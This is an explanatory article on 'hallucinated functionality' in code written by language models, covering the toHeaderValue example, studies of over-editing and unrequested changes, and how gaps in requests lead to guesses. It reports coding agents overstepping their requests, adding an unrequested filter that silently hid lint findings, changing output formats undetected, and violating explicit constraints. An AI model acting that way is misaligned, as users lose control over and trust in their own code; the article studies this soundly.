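# Hallucinated functionality in code written by language models

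## What hallucinated functionality is

Hallucinated functionality is behaviour that a language model adds to a program although nobody requested it, and for which neither the user nor the model can later establish a reason. Language models are machine-learning systems that continue text, including program code, and in 2026 they write a great deal of software. Most of that code has a clear purpose, but occasionally a piece of it runs without error and has a definite effect on the program's output, yet nobody can work out what it is for.

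*LLMs and almost good code*, a programmer's 2026 blog post on Entropic Thoughts, gives a small example. The programmer had a leading model generate a routine change to a project at work. The change was just over 200 lines, most of them new, and included a 24-line function named `toHeaderValue`. The function was meant to turn any user-supplied string into a safe value for an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that browsers and web servers exchange before the content itself. Unsafe values are a known hazard because a line break can end the header early and let an attacker add other headers.

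The function first deletes unprintable characters, including line breaks, then replaces every slash and backslash with an underscore, and finally percent-encodes the result. Unaccented letters, digits and twelve punctuation marks stay unchanged. Every other character becomes one or more bytes, each written as a percent sign and two hexadecimal (base-16) digits. The twelve marks are exactly those allowed by the current standard for this encoding, *Indicating Character Encoding and Language for HTTP Header Field Parameters* (Reschke, 2017).

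| Input | Output of the function | Output of the encoding step alone |
|---|---|---|
| `a b` | `a%20b` | `a%20b` |
| `a/b` | `a_b` | `a%2Fb` |
| `a\b` | `a_b` | `a%5Cb` |
| `a`, line break, `b` | `ab` | `a%0Ab` |

The encoding step contains a branch that puts a zero in front of any lone hexadecimal digit, so that a line break, which is byte 10, would come out as `%0A` instead of `%A`. That branch can never run, because only bytes below 16 have a one-digit hexadecimal form and the first step has already deleted every character that would produce one. The programmer had accepted the code and found this out by luck, because the project's automatic checks reject any change containing a statement that no test has run.

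The slash replacement does run, on every input that contains a slash, but it is not needed to make the header safe. Slashes are legal in headers (the one that gives a web page's type usually contains `text/html`), and the encoding step would have turned them into `%2F` anyway. The receiver can turn `%2F` back into a slash, but it cannot tell which character an underscore replaced, if any, because `a/b`, `a\b` and `a_b` all arrive as `a_b`.

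Replacing slashes would make sense in a function that prepares file names for downloads. Web servers use the Content-Disposition header to propose these names, and Reschke (2011), in *Use of the Content-Disposition Header Field in the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP)*, warns the receiving software never to trust folder names in them. A name with slashes could cause the saved file to overwrite a system file. The extended form of the file name in that header also uses the same percent-encoding as `toHeaderValue`. However, the standard makes handling slashes the recipient's job, not the sender's.

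But the function's name doesn't refer to files, and the programmer describes the input only as an arbitrary string from a user. The post doesn't specify which header the value was for. The programmer then wrote a version 15 lines shorter that drops the padding branch and uses a library for the encoding, but still replaces slashes.

The slash replacement is a suspected case of hallucinated functionality, but the code alone is not enough to confirm it. The programmer may have known that the value was a file name and not thought this worth mentioning. Or a person tidying up may have carried the line across because it looked deliberate. The model may also have copied the replacement from a neighbouring function where it had a good purpose, since the change mostly mirrored code that the project already had.

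### Models, agents, patches and tests

The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or fragments of words. In Willison's example, the words "the cat sat on the", with the space after them, become six numbers. The model also generates its answer one token at a time, and `toHeaderValue` was a few hundred tokens long. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to send the whole exchange again each time to continue a conversation.

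Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, defines agents as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent is a language model set up to work this way, and its tools are functions that the surrounding software provides, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. Given a request, the agent typically reads some files, changes them, runs the program, receives the error messages as new text, and continues until it produces a final answer. A person may not look at any of this until the end.

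The person then receives a patch, which is the set of changes made to the program for one task. Programmers rely heavily on tests to judge it. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The check that decides whether a program is acceptable, most often a set of tests, is usually called the oracle.

### The three conditions

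The slash replacement is suspicious because, as far as anyone can tell, nobody requested it. It also isn't needed to make a header safe, and no reader of the post can establish a reason for it. Hallucinated functionality is behaviour that meets all three of these conditions, each of which takes some care to apply.

Code is unrequested if it goes beyond both what the request states and what it clearly implies. A request for a safe header value, for example, clearly implies encoding certain characters, even though nobody would list them. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, uses a similar category, "unrequested changes", which covers modifications the user did not ask for, edits to unrelated files, and changes the user has to step in and revert. What counts as unrequested depends on the wording of the request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of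 the company's Claude models, contrasts the bare request "Create an analytics dashboard" with a longer version that also asks for as many relevant features as possible. An export button that nobody mentioned is arguably unrequested under the first wording, but the second covers it. The programmer at Entropic Thoughts did not publish the prompt behind `toHeaderValue`, so it is likely, but not confirmed, that the slash replacement meets this first condition.

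Whether code is needed is easier to determine, though this measures something slightly different. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, divide a patch into blocks of changed lines, undo one block at a time and run the oracle on the result. A block counts as needed if the program now fails and as unneeded if it still passes. This classification depends on the oracle. A block that no test depends on may still do something the developer wanted, so they treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the true excess.

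The opposite mistake is also possible, because tests can require behaviour that the task doesn't. The model that wrote `toHeaderValue` also wrote its tests. The automatic check flagged only the padding branch, so some test presumably ran the slash replacement. If that test expects `a_b`, deleting the replacement makes it fail, and the replacement counts as needed because of a test the model itself wrote.

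The remaining condition concerns reasons. The cause of a piece of code is what made the model write it, and the purpose is a use the code could serve. Purposes are easy to invent. Anyone with a little knowledge of web standards can produce the file-name story, and a language model can produce it faster. Establishing a reason takes evidence that connects the purpose to this particular code, such as a sentence in the request, a written requirement, a bug report that the line addresses, or a note that predates the question.

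The label can therefore be temporary. If the programmer later added that the value is used as a file name in a Content-Disposition header, the slash replacement would have an established purpose and would stop being a candidate, even though the code had not changed. The definition matches the problem facing the program's maintainers, who cannot tell whether deleting the line is safe, although a temporary label may seem awkward.

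None of the three conditions implies another. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a database column, and the agent also edits a nightly export script that the user had forgotten about and that would have crashed on the new name. Nobody requested that edit, but the task needs it and the reason is obvious. A log message that the user requested to watch the program at work has a known reason, but the program does its task just as well without it. The best-known example of code that people wanted and need but cannot fully explain was written by a human. The 1999 video game *Quake III Arena* contains a fast routine for estimating inverse square roots that is useless without the constant 0x5F3759DF. Mathematicians can explain why a number close to that one works, but nobody knows how its author arrived at that exact value.

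The padding branch in `toHeaderValue` is another mixed case. No input to the function can trigger it, so no test of the whole function could show that it is needed. But the reason for it is easy to find. Percent-encoding requires two digits, and without the padding a line break followed by the letter b would come out as `%Ab`, which a decoder would read as the single byte AB. Entropic Thoughts adds that an encoder should not rely on a filter elsewhere in the function to stay correct. The branch is clumsy, but it is not hallucinated functionality, because it has a clear purpose and adds no behaviour.

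Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* (2026), an essay by a software developer turned interface designer, describes a case that comes closer to meeting all three conditions. The designer asked an AI assistant for a simple lint rule, which defines a suspicious pattern for a tool to report when it scans source code. The rule was supposed to detect broadly. The designer later noticed an unfamiliar constant in the code scrolling past and asked what it was for. It was part of an elaborate filtering system that the assistant had built around the rule, with heuristics that silently discarded some findings. The request is known, at least in outline, and the filter went against it. The designer reports asking many times over several weeks why the assistant did such things and never getting a clear answer.

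That is one person's recollection, and the complaint about unclear answers covers the whole period, not the filter in particular. The filter may have been meant to reduce false alarms, since programmers do add filters to lint rules for that reason. But the designer could only guess at this, and meanwhile the filter was hiding results.

Researchers can count unrequested code by comparing a patch with the request, and unneeded code by deleting pieces and running tests. To count code for which no reason can be established, they would have to investigate every piece. Published figures therefore mostly describe unrequested and unneeded code, and an unknown part of that code is hallucinated functionality.

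### Invented packages, bugs and useful extras

In programming, "hallucination" usually means a reference to something that does not exist, rather than hallucinated functionality. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, uses the word only for such references, typically to a method or an entire software library that the model made up, and distinguishes them from bugs. The most studied kind involves packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, define package hallucination as recommending or importing a package that does not exist, and they explain that in the programming language Rust this ordinarily causes the program to fail to build.

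That failure distinguishes invented packages from hallucinated functionality. Willison points out that an invented method produces an error message as soon as the code runs. An agent that runs its own code will often see the error and fix it without help. `toHeaderValue` produces no such error, because it compiles, every name in it refers to something that exists, and compilers don't check whether a line has a purpose. Willison worries more about mistakes that the machine does not catch at once, and hallucinated functionality is one of them.

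Invented package names can be an exception, because an attacker can register one and put malicious code behind it. The reference then works, but it loads the attacker's code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models of that year on 199,840 pieces of generated Python and JavaScript and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist. Within six months, somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names, and one name acquired malware after the test runs. Even then, the problem is what the name leads to, as the reason for importing the package is usually clear from the code that uses it.

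The phrase "hallucinated feature" has another meaning in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. ChatGPT had been wrongly telling people that Soundslice, a website for digitising sheet music, could read a plain-text notation for guitar. So many users tried it that the developers gave in and built the feature. Here the model made a false claim about a product, and human developers then deliberately wrote the code to make it true.

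Hallucinated functionality is harder to distinguish from ordinary bugs, and sometimes it can't be done. A bug is a departure from what somebody intended, so describing one requires knowing the intention. The slash replacement does exactly what the code specifies, but whether that is wrong depends on the reason for it, which is missing. Replacing slashes with underscores is a precaution in a file name, but it corrupts the data in a header that contains a folder path or a date with slashes. The lint filter was a bug as well as hallucinated functionality, because the designer had asked for broad detection and could point to how the filter differed from that request.

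Many additions that nobody requested have an obvious use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, includes a task in which an agent had to complete one function, `_open_resource`, in a copy of the feedparser library. The agent completed it, then created a new file, `test_open_resource.py`, and ran it to check the work. The benchmark counts the extra file as a violation, and someone who wanted only one file changed might well be annoyed, but the file's purpose is clear. In another example, an agent filled in the missing logic correctly and also reworded the existing explanatory text. This is over-editing, which means changing more of an existing program than the task requires. The rewording did not change the program's behaviour.

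### Ghost features

The most closely related problem is the ghost feature, which the developer Ben Houston (2025) describes in *Ghost Features* as functionality that persists after the intent behind it has disappeared. Houston's examples include a switch in the interface that no longer controls anything, a validation rule for logic that has since changed, and a configuration setting that was meant to be temporary. Ghost features build up gradually. An agent implements a feature well, and a later request changes only part of it. The agent leaves alone whatever the request does not mention, so after several rounds the program contains code that still works but no longer serves a purpose.

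Houston's introduction also mentions features that nobody asked for, but the definition of a ghost feature requires a purpose that once existed. Somebody with access to the old requests and earlier versions of the program can in principle find when the switch controlled something and when it stopped. But if they trace hallucinated functionality back to the patch that introduced it, they find that it had no purpose even then.

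Human programmers probably wrote more useless code than Houston suggests in arguing that ghost features used to be uncommon because every line of code had a human advocate. Programmers already had the term "oxbow code" for fragments that a program once needed and no longer uses, and since at least the 1990s they have used "cargo cult programming" for including code as a ritual, without understanding whether it does anything. Cargo cult programming resembles hallucinated functionality more closely, since the code may never have had a use in the program where it ended up.

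Someone who finds an unexplained line in a finished program usually cannot tell whether it is left over from an earlier purpose or never had one. Houston observes that later developers and agents tend to assume leftover code still matters, so they build on it or at least leave it in place. The same assumption protects code that never had a purpose. It would explain how a replacement of slashes with underscores could survive a careful programmer's rewrite, which was meant only to remove what the function did not need.

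## Which forms it takes and how often

Nobody has counted how often language models write code like the slash replacement in `toHeaderValue`. Researchers have counted useless statements in generated programs and, more recently, repairs and patches larger than the task required. None of them tested whether anyone could work out a reason for the extra code, so their figures cover broader categories, mostly unrequested code and over-editing.

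### Useless statements

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) published an early, detailed classification of hallucinations in generated code. They collected 3,120 programs that five models had written for 624 tasks, some standalone exercises and the rest functions from real Python and Java projects. Annotators with programming experience read every program and marked the parts they considered hallucinated. They found 1,212 such snippets in 1,134 of the programs (about 36%).

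About 40% of the snippets contradicted the request, and 35% contradicted general knowledge, most often about how a library or the project worked. The remaining quarter contradicted other code in the same program. These included "useless statements", which made up 6.60% of all snippets. Most of them (6.02%) ran without affecting the output, and the others (0.58%) could never run. There were about 80 useless statements in total, so fewer than 3% of the programs had one.

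The published example is a program by CodeLlama-7B for finding the smallest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. The program goes through the list and keeps a running total. The last line of its loop subtracts an old number from the total only once the position counter has reached the length of the list, but the counter always stops one short of that. The subtraction therefore never happens, and for the list 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 4 the program returns 2 instead of 1.

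That line is useless, but it is recognisably a failed attempt to drop a number from a sliding window. A common technique for problems of this kind moves such a window along the list, adding each new number and dropping the oldest. Most programs with useless statements were wrong. Only 5.48% of those with a statement that ran without effect passed their tests, compared with 54.73% of the programs without any hallucination. The pass rate was 57.14% where the statement could never run, but that is only four programs out of seven.

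These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Besides CodeLlama-7B, the models were two small versions of DeepSeek-Coder, a preview of GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1. Their average pass rates were between 26% and 48%. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, already wrote few useless statements.

Liu and colleagues' definition remains more useful, and it explains why their count could include so little hallucinated functionality. They required an "explicit semantic conflict" between the code and an established fact from the request, the surrounding code or public knowledge, and the conflict had to be obvious without much reasoning. In one task, a program set the second entry of a number sequence to 1 although the description required 3, and they counted this as a hallucination. Another program failed because it tried to use an entry before calculating it, but they treated this as a reasoning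 error because it did not directly contradict the description.

Under this definition, the padding branch in `toHeaderValue` would probably count as a useless statement because it can never run, even though its purpose is easy to find. The slash replacement has no purpose, but the definition would exclude it because it runs, changes the output, and doesn't contradict any request the programmer is known to have made. The filter in the lint rule would qualify, but only because it went against the request.

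The annotators also recorded a cause for each hallucination. They attributed 80.86% of the hallucinated programs at least partly to the model itself, but they chose this label whenever the request had no obvious flaw, so it doesn't identify what made the model write a particular line.

### Later classifications

Most of the other schemes proposed since then barely cover working code that nobody requested. In *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing schemes and sorted hallucinations by their visible result: the code doesn't parse, it crashes, it does the wrong thing, or it is of poor quality. They put extraneous and unnecessary code in the poor-quality group, under "code smell", a programmers' term for signs of bad design. They consider such code harmful to maintenance but not critical for security or performance. That judgment is reasonable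 for an unused variable assignment, but it seems too mild for an unrequested filter that hides results.

Other schemes classify hallucinations by what happens when the program runs. One is CodeHalu, by Tian and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues describe as having categories for failures of mapping, naming, resources and logic. Such schemes have nothing to classify when a program runs and passes its tests.

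The definition in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) would fit the slash replacement better. It includes plausible code that relies on "context-unsupported elements", and nothing in the published context supports replacing slashes. But the paper's categories are narrower than its definition. They cover false knowledge about languages and libraries, failure to do what the task requires, and conflicts with the environment in which the program runs. A function that does everything the task requires and something more doesn't clearly fit any of them.

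In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) examined the steps before a model's final output. They had models turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the parts of a planned program and how they relate. They then compared the requirements with the model's reasoning trace, and the trace with the code for the finished diagram. With DeepSeek-R1, most discrepancies were between the trace and the diagram. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most were between the requirements and the trace, though they examined only 20 traces from that model.

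This comparison can show whether an element that nobody requested was already in the trace or appeared only in the final output, but not why it was added. Class diagrams don't run, so the results may not carry over to the behaviour of programs.

### Small bugs and large repairs

Over-editing is easier to measure than hallucination if the smallest sufficient edit is known. For ordinary bugs it rarely is, and a large patch may be large for a good reason. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided this problem in *When Models Edit Too Much* by creating the bugs themselves.

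They took 400 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection in which each task has a reference solution and tests. They put one or two small errors into each solution, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a list position that was off by one, and kept the damaged program only if it failed its tests. They therefore knew how to repair each program. Half of the tasks needed a change to a single token (one word, number, operator or punctuation mark in the code), and none needed changes to more than two lines.

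Their main measure compares three versions of each function: the corrupted one (C), the known repair (G) and the model's repair (M). The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess edit distance is the model's distance from the corrupted function minus that of the known repair:

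E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a corrupted function has 50 tokens, one of which is wrong. The known repair replaces this token, so its distance is 1/50, or 0.02. A model that makes the same change has an excess of zero. If the model also adds a 30-token input check, it has made 31 changes and its version has 80 tokens. Its distance is then 31/80, or about 0.39, and its excess is about 0.37. Comments and layout don't affect the result because the researchers removed them before comparing.

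One task contained an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the input, converted it to a different numerical type, masked missing values and resampled a curve. This repair passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The researchers then gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five repairs all passed, the typical repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model, so the task did not require a rewrite.

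The full comparison covers 50 settings because many models appear both with and without a reasoning trace. The average excess was 0.195. The table shows six of the settings with reasoning. The last column gives the excess when the request also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model | Repairs that pass, plain request | Excess, plain request | Excess, request to keep code |
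|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The functions averaged about 110 tokens. At that length, a model that made the correct repair and inserted nearly 50 further tokens would have an excess of 0.30. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired most of the functions without adding that much.

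A high excess does not prove that the extra edits were unnecessary, since a model may have found a different repair that is just as good. An annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. Separately, three developers compared 100 pairs of repairs and judged which one in each pair was more faithful to the original. When there was a clear majority, its choice matched the measure's ranking 97% of the time. The annotator's audit is small and depends on one person's judgement, but it suggests that the measure is wrong for about one in six high-excess repairs, which is good enough for comparing models.

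### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs by five models on a larger set of 2,000 corrupted functions to find out what the models had added. Of these, 8,195 passed the tests. About a third of the passing repairs changed no more than the known repair did, while 530 (6.5%) were heavily over-edited, with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 drew up five categories and labelled those 530 repairs, then labelled all 8,195 in a later round. One repair can have several labels.

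| Category | Share of the 530 | Share of all 8,195 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | about 25% | Parses JSON text, handles several input types and rejects infinite values, where one condition was wrong |
| Data-flow rewrite: solves the task again | 63.2% | about 14% | Counts fruit with new dictionaries and loops, where the check for empty input was wrong |
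| Contract drift: changes outputs or side effects | 34.7% | about 19% | Writes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion: adds plotting or reporting | 23.6% | about 12% | Adds a curve, lines for the mean and spread, a legend and a grid to a plot, where two numbers were wrong |
| Dependency fallback: adds backup resources or data | 3.2% | about 0.3% | Adds a built-in list of common words to ignore |

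The shares of all 8,195 repairs are estimates, averaged from the published shares for five ranges of excess and weighted by the number of repairs in each range. They show that additions also occur outside the extreme cases. Roughly one passing repair in eight included a feature such as extra plotting, although the task was only to correct one or two small errors.

These categories differ in how close they are to hallucinated functionality. A data-flow rewrite may produce the same results by a different route, in which case it adds no behaviour. Feature accretion adds behaviour with an obvious use, such as a legend on a plot. It resembles the unrequested test file that an agent left behind in the feedparser task.

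The purpose of defensive code is less clear. In general it protects the program from bad input, but that could justify almost any check, and it doesn't explain why a function that plots numbers should also accept JSON text. Before removing the code, a later maintainer would have to find out whether any caller passes JSON text. In the benchmark, the reference solution never needed it.

Contract drift comes closest. In the published example, GPT-5.5 had to repair a program that logs processor usage. The original wrote each measurement on a separate line, but the repaired version writes them all as a single array, which would break any program that reads the log line by line. The tests did not detect the change. As with the slash replacement, it is easy to think of a purpose (the whole file is now one valid JSON value), but nothing in the task indicates that this was the reason for the change.

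The labels are least reliable for contract drift. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed well on four of the categories but only moderately on contract drift, with a score of 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is understandable, because judging whether a change in output matters requires some idea of who uses it. The other labels seem fairly reliable. Among the repairs that were no larger than the known repair, 98.3% received no label.

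GPT-5.5 itself wrote 213 of the 530 heavily over-edited repairs (40%), so the examples partly reflect one model's tendencies. Without its repairs, the share of defensive generalization falls from 64.2% to 53.0%, and the share of feature accretion rises from 23.6% to 30.0%.

### Bugs, reasoning and model size

Some bugs led to much larger repairs than others. The average excess was highest (0.353) for errors in the limits of a slice, an expression that extracts part of a list. Errors in list positions (0.244) and sort direction (0.239) followed. Difficulty does not explain this, because the models repaired 87% of the slice errors, a higher rate than for the other bugs that led to large edits.

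Zhu and colleagues suspect that ambiguity is the cause. A wrong list position may look like a sign that the function lacks safety checks in general, so the model rewrites the surrounding code too. This explanation is plausible and fits how common defensive code is, but they did not test it.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on the models' repairs. With the plain request, it slightly reduced excess editing for most of the models in a matched comparison, but Claude Opus 4.7 did marginally worse with it. GPT-5.5's edits were about the same size either way, but reasoning made its repairs more complicated, as measured by a score for added branches and nesting. When the request asked the models to keep the original code, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 worse.

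Larger models did not reliably produce less excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), larger models generally repaired more functions, but the average excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A stronger model can do more of what the user wants, but it also generates more possible additions to the function.

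### Asking for less, and training for it

Adding one clause to the request had a larger and more consistent effect than reasoning. The plain request ended with the words "Fix and complete my function." In the other version, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With this clause, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. The average share of repairs that passed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

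This result also makes the original figure harder to interpret. A request to "complete" a function could be read as an invitation to add whatever seems to be missing, and under that reading some of the extra input checks were arguably requested. They were still unneeded, since the known repair passed the same tests without them. However, both versions of the request used the word "complete", and two thirds of the excess remained even when the models were told to preserve the code.

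Stricter wording reduced the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 with the plain request and 0.074 with the added clause. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced it to 0.035, and limiting the patch to three edited lines reduced it to 0.024. The share of passing repairs stayed at around 80% throughout. A three-line limit is practical only when the user already knows that the bug is small, as every bug in this benchmark was.

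Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, out of this habit. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A repair scored −0.2 if it failed the tests and 0.1 minus its excess if it passed. The hypothetical repair with the 30-token input check would therefore score about 0.10 − 0.37 = −0.27, lower than a repair that didn't fix the bug.

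The trained model passed 78% of the tasks involving kinds of bug that were absent from its training, with an average excess of only 0.050. The excess was 0.189 when the researchers rewarded passing the tests regardless of the size of the edit, a reward that gives a model no incentive to leave working code as it is.

When the model was simply shown examples of minimal repairs, it passed 93% of the tasks with familiar kinds of bug but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general coding benchmark dropped from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark score almost unchanged, at 33.2%.

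Training also reduced the model's excess on bugs that human programmers had made in Java, from 0.114 to 0.060. However, the model repaired only about 7% of these bugs with or without the training, so the comparison involves few and probably easy cases. The study covered only local repairs to short functions, and a model that has learned to change as little as possible might be a poor choice for building a new feature.

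### Longer patches in real projects

Coding agents usually work on whole projects, where no one can find the smallest repair by reversing an artificial error. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead compared agents' patches with human-written reference patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. They kept only the patches that passed all the tests. To focus on the program itself, they left out newly added files, changes to tests and everything that was not Python.

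For every model, more than 15% of the remaining patches had over 1.5 times as many characters as the reference. Newer models tended to write longer patches. Success at solving the problems was largely unrelated to length.

The researchers then had two small models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, explain why the longer patches were longer. The models could choose among five reasons and name several for the same patch:

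| Reason | Share of longer patches | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | around 60% | The same logic in more lines |
| Scope creep | 50–65% | Added features or changed behaviour, but also reformatting and edits to unrelated comments |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Error handling and input checks that the reference patch lacks |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | Comments and descriptions |
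| Overengineering | around 10% | New classes, settings or layers that the fix does not need |

Only some of this is unrequested behaviour. Verbose code and documentation can make a patch tedious to read without changing what the program does, and even scope creep includes moved line breaks. Defensive code appears much less often in these patches than in the heavily over-edited repairs, but the two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from whole patches and the second from short functions with extreme edits.

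The instructions also biased the two models towards finding fault. They described the reference patch as minimal and optimal, and required at least one reason for every longer patch. An agent that had handled a case the human developer forgot would still have received a label, most likely "overly defensive" or "scope creep". Length is also a weak sign of excess. Goel and colleagues deleted code and reran the tests instead of measuring length, and found that 11% of the code units in agents' patches were unneeded.

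Wang and colleagues also asked the same two models whether each passing patch did anything different from the reference patch, this time accepting "no difference" as an answer. This comparison is more informative about behaviour. Both models reported a difference in 57% of the patches. Many of these differences need not be mistakes, since problem descriptions often leave details open and tests rarely cover all of them. Around 20% of the patches left out something that the reference patch did.

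More than 10% of the patches contained functional changes that were unrelated to the problem and absent from the reference patch. Under the instructions, this category included new features but excluded comments, formatting and other changes that don't affect behaviour. The figure is therefore the closest these studies come to a rate of unrequested behaviour in realistic work. It is rough because the two models often disagreed about how to categorise a difference. They were also given only the problem description and the two patches, so they could not account for any reason the agent may have had for the change based on the rest of the project.

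## How gaps in the request lead to unrequested code

A request for a program is almost always less detailed than the program, so whoever writes the code has to fill in the missing details. For example, "Save the report" doesn't specify the file name, folder or format that the function needs. A human programmer might ask about some of these, but a language model usually fills them all in without asking and returns finished code, some of which may be unrequested.

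### One request, many programs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define precisely when a gap in a request matters. A request is ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible readings, I and I′, and there is some input x for which the two readings require different outputs:

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)

In one example, the request is for items "filtered by" a threshold. That wording fits both a program that keeps the items above the threshold and one that keeps the items at or below it.

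Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, sort such gaps into ten kinds. "Save the report" can leave a gap of every kind, as these invented examples show:

| Kind of gap | Question left open | Possible guess in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Is "the report" what the screen shows, or all the data behind it? | Saves every row, including those the user had hidden |
| Behaviour | What happens to an existing file with the same name? | Overwrites it |
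| Edge cases | What if the folder does not exist? | Creates it |
| Indices and ranges | Does the report include today's unfinished figures? | Stops at midnight |
| Ordering and atomicity | What remains if the program crashes halfway? | Writes a temporary file, then renames it |
| Output format | Is it a PDF, a spreadsheet or plain text? | Writes comma-separated text |
| Comparison rules | Which of two rows with the same date comes first? | Sorts them by customer name |
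| Units | Which time zone do the times use? | Converts them to UTC |
| Collection semantics | Which earlier reports stay in the folder? | Keeps the ten newest and deletes the rest |
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places do the amounts have? | Rounds to two |

If a request left ten questions open, and each had only two reasonable answers that did not depend on the other answers, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different programs would fit the request.

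When a request leaves gaps, more than one program can satisfy it, and the model has to return one of them. If the request doesn't say what to do when a file already exists, the program will still do something. In Python, the usual way of opening a file for writing erases the old contents without warning. The model fills each gap with code that is likely given the request, the surrounding project and its training. Yang and colleagues found that models given the same ambiguous request several times often produced programs that behaved differently.

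Nothing in this process requires the model to mark its guesses. The line `round(total, 2)` looks the same whether the user requested two decimal places, the project's other reports use them, or the model guessed. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask questions, includes an example in which the user wants some items "organized". CodeLlama-70B replied with code that sorts them by ID in ascending order. The reply described the sort accurately but did not mention that the user might have meant something else. GPT-5 Coder replied with a question about whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction.

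Some of the guesses in the table are unavoidable, because every program that saves a report must use some format. Others are additions, such as a rule for deleting old reports. A program can save a report without such a rule, and the request gives no reason to consider one. A gap in the request therefore explains the choice of format but only partly explains the rule about old reports. The second kind of guess is closer to hallucinated functionality, because a maintainer may find no sign that it was needed.

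An ambiguous request can also lead to code that seems to have no reason but follows from the request. Another request in Yang and colleagues' benchmark is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it." If "it" means the sorted list, the program returns the distinct elements in order. If "it" means the original list, a program that follows the request literally sorts the list, stores the result, never uses it, and returns the distinct elements of the original. The user requested this sort, although the program doesn't need it.

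### Complaints from real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such problems in 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer objected to or corrected the agent's actions, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support. Each of the remaining 16,118 episodes could have several labels.

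The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes. In 44.10% of those cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, instead of separate numbered pages. Both are common ways to present a long list.

Another 10.20% of episodes involved what Tang and colleagues call self-initiated overreach, where the agent went beyond the request. Some agents treated a question as permission to change the code, and others added infrastructure or architectural changes to a narrow task. Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% also involved a misreading.

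However, the most common problem behind complaints (38.33%) was that the agent violated an explicit constraint, not that the request had gaps. In one case, a developer asked for minimal code, and the agent still added edge-case checks for data that the program had already validated. The filter that hid results from the lint rule may be another example, in which case a more complete request might not have prevented it.

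These percentages are based on complaints, so they omit additions that the developer never noticed or quietly deleted. Unnoticed additions are the most likely to puzzle a maintainer later. The labels for causes are also less reliable than the others. GPT-5.4's cause labels matched those of human experts in 72% of a sample of 100 episodes.

### Do fuller specifications help?

If models guess when a request has gaps, filling those gaps first should lead to fewer wrong guesses. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* with 72 participants who had taken courses on writing software requirements. Each participant used ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, to write one of two Python functions. One suggests meeting times that fit "typical working hours" and avoid existing appointments. The other checks whether limited resources can satisfy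 a list of requests. Neither description includes all the rules, and the first does not specify the working hours.

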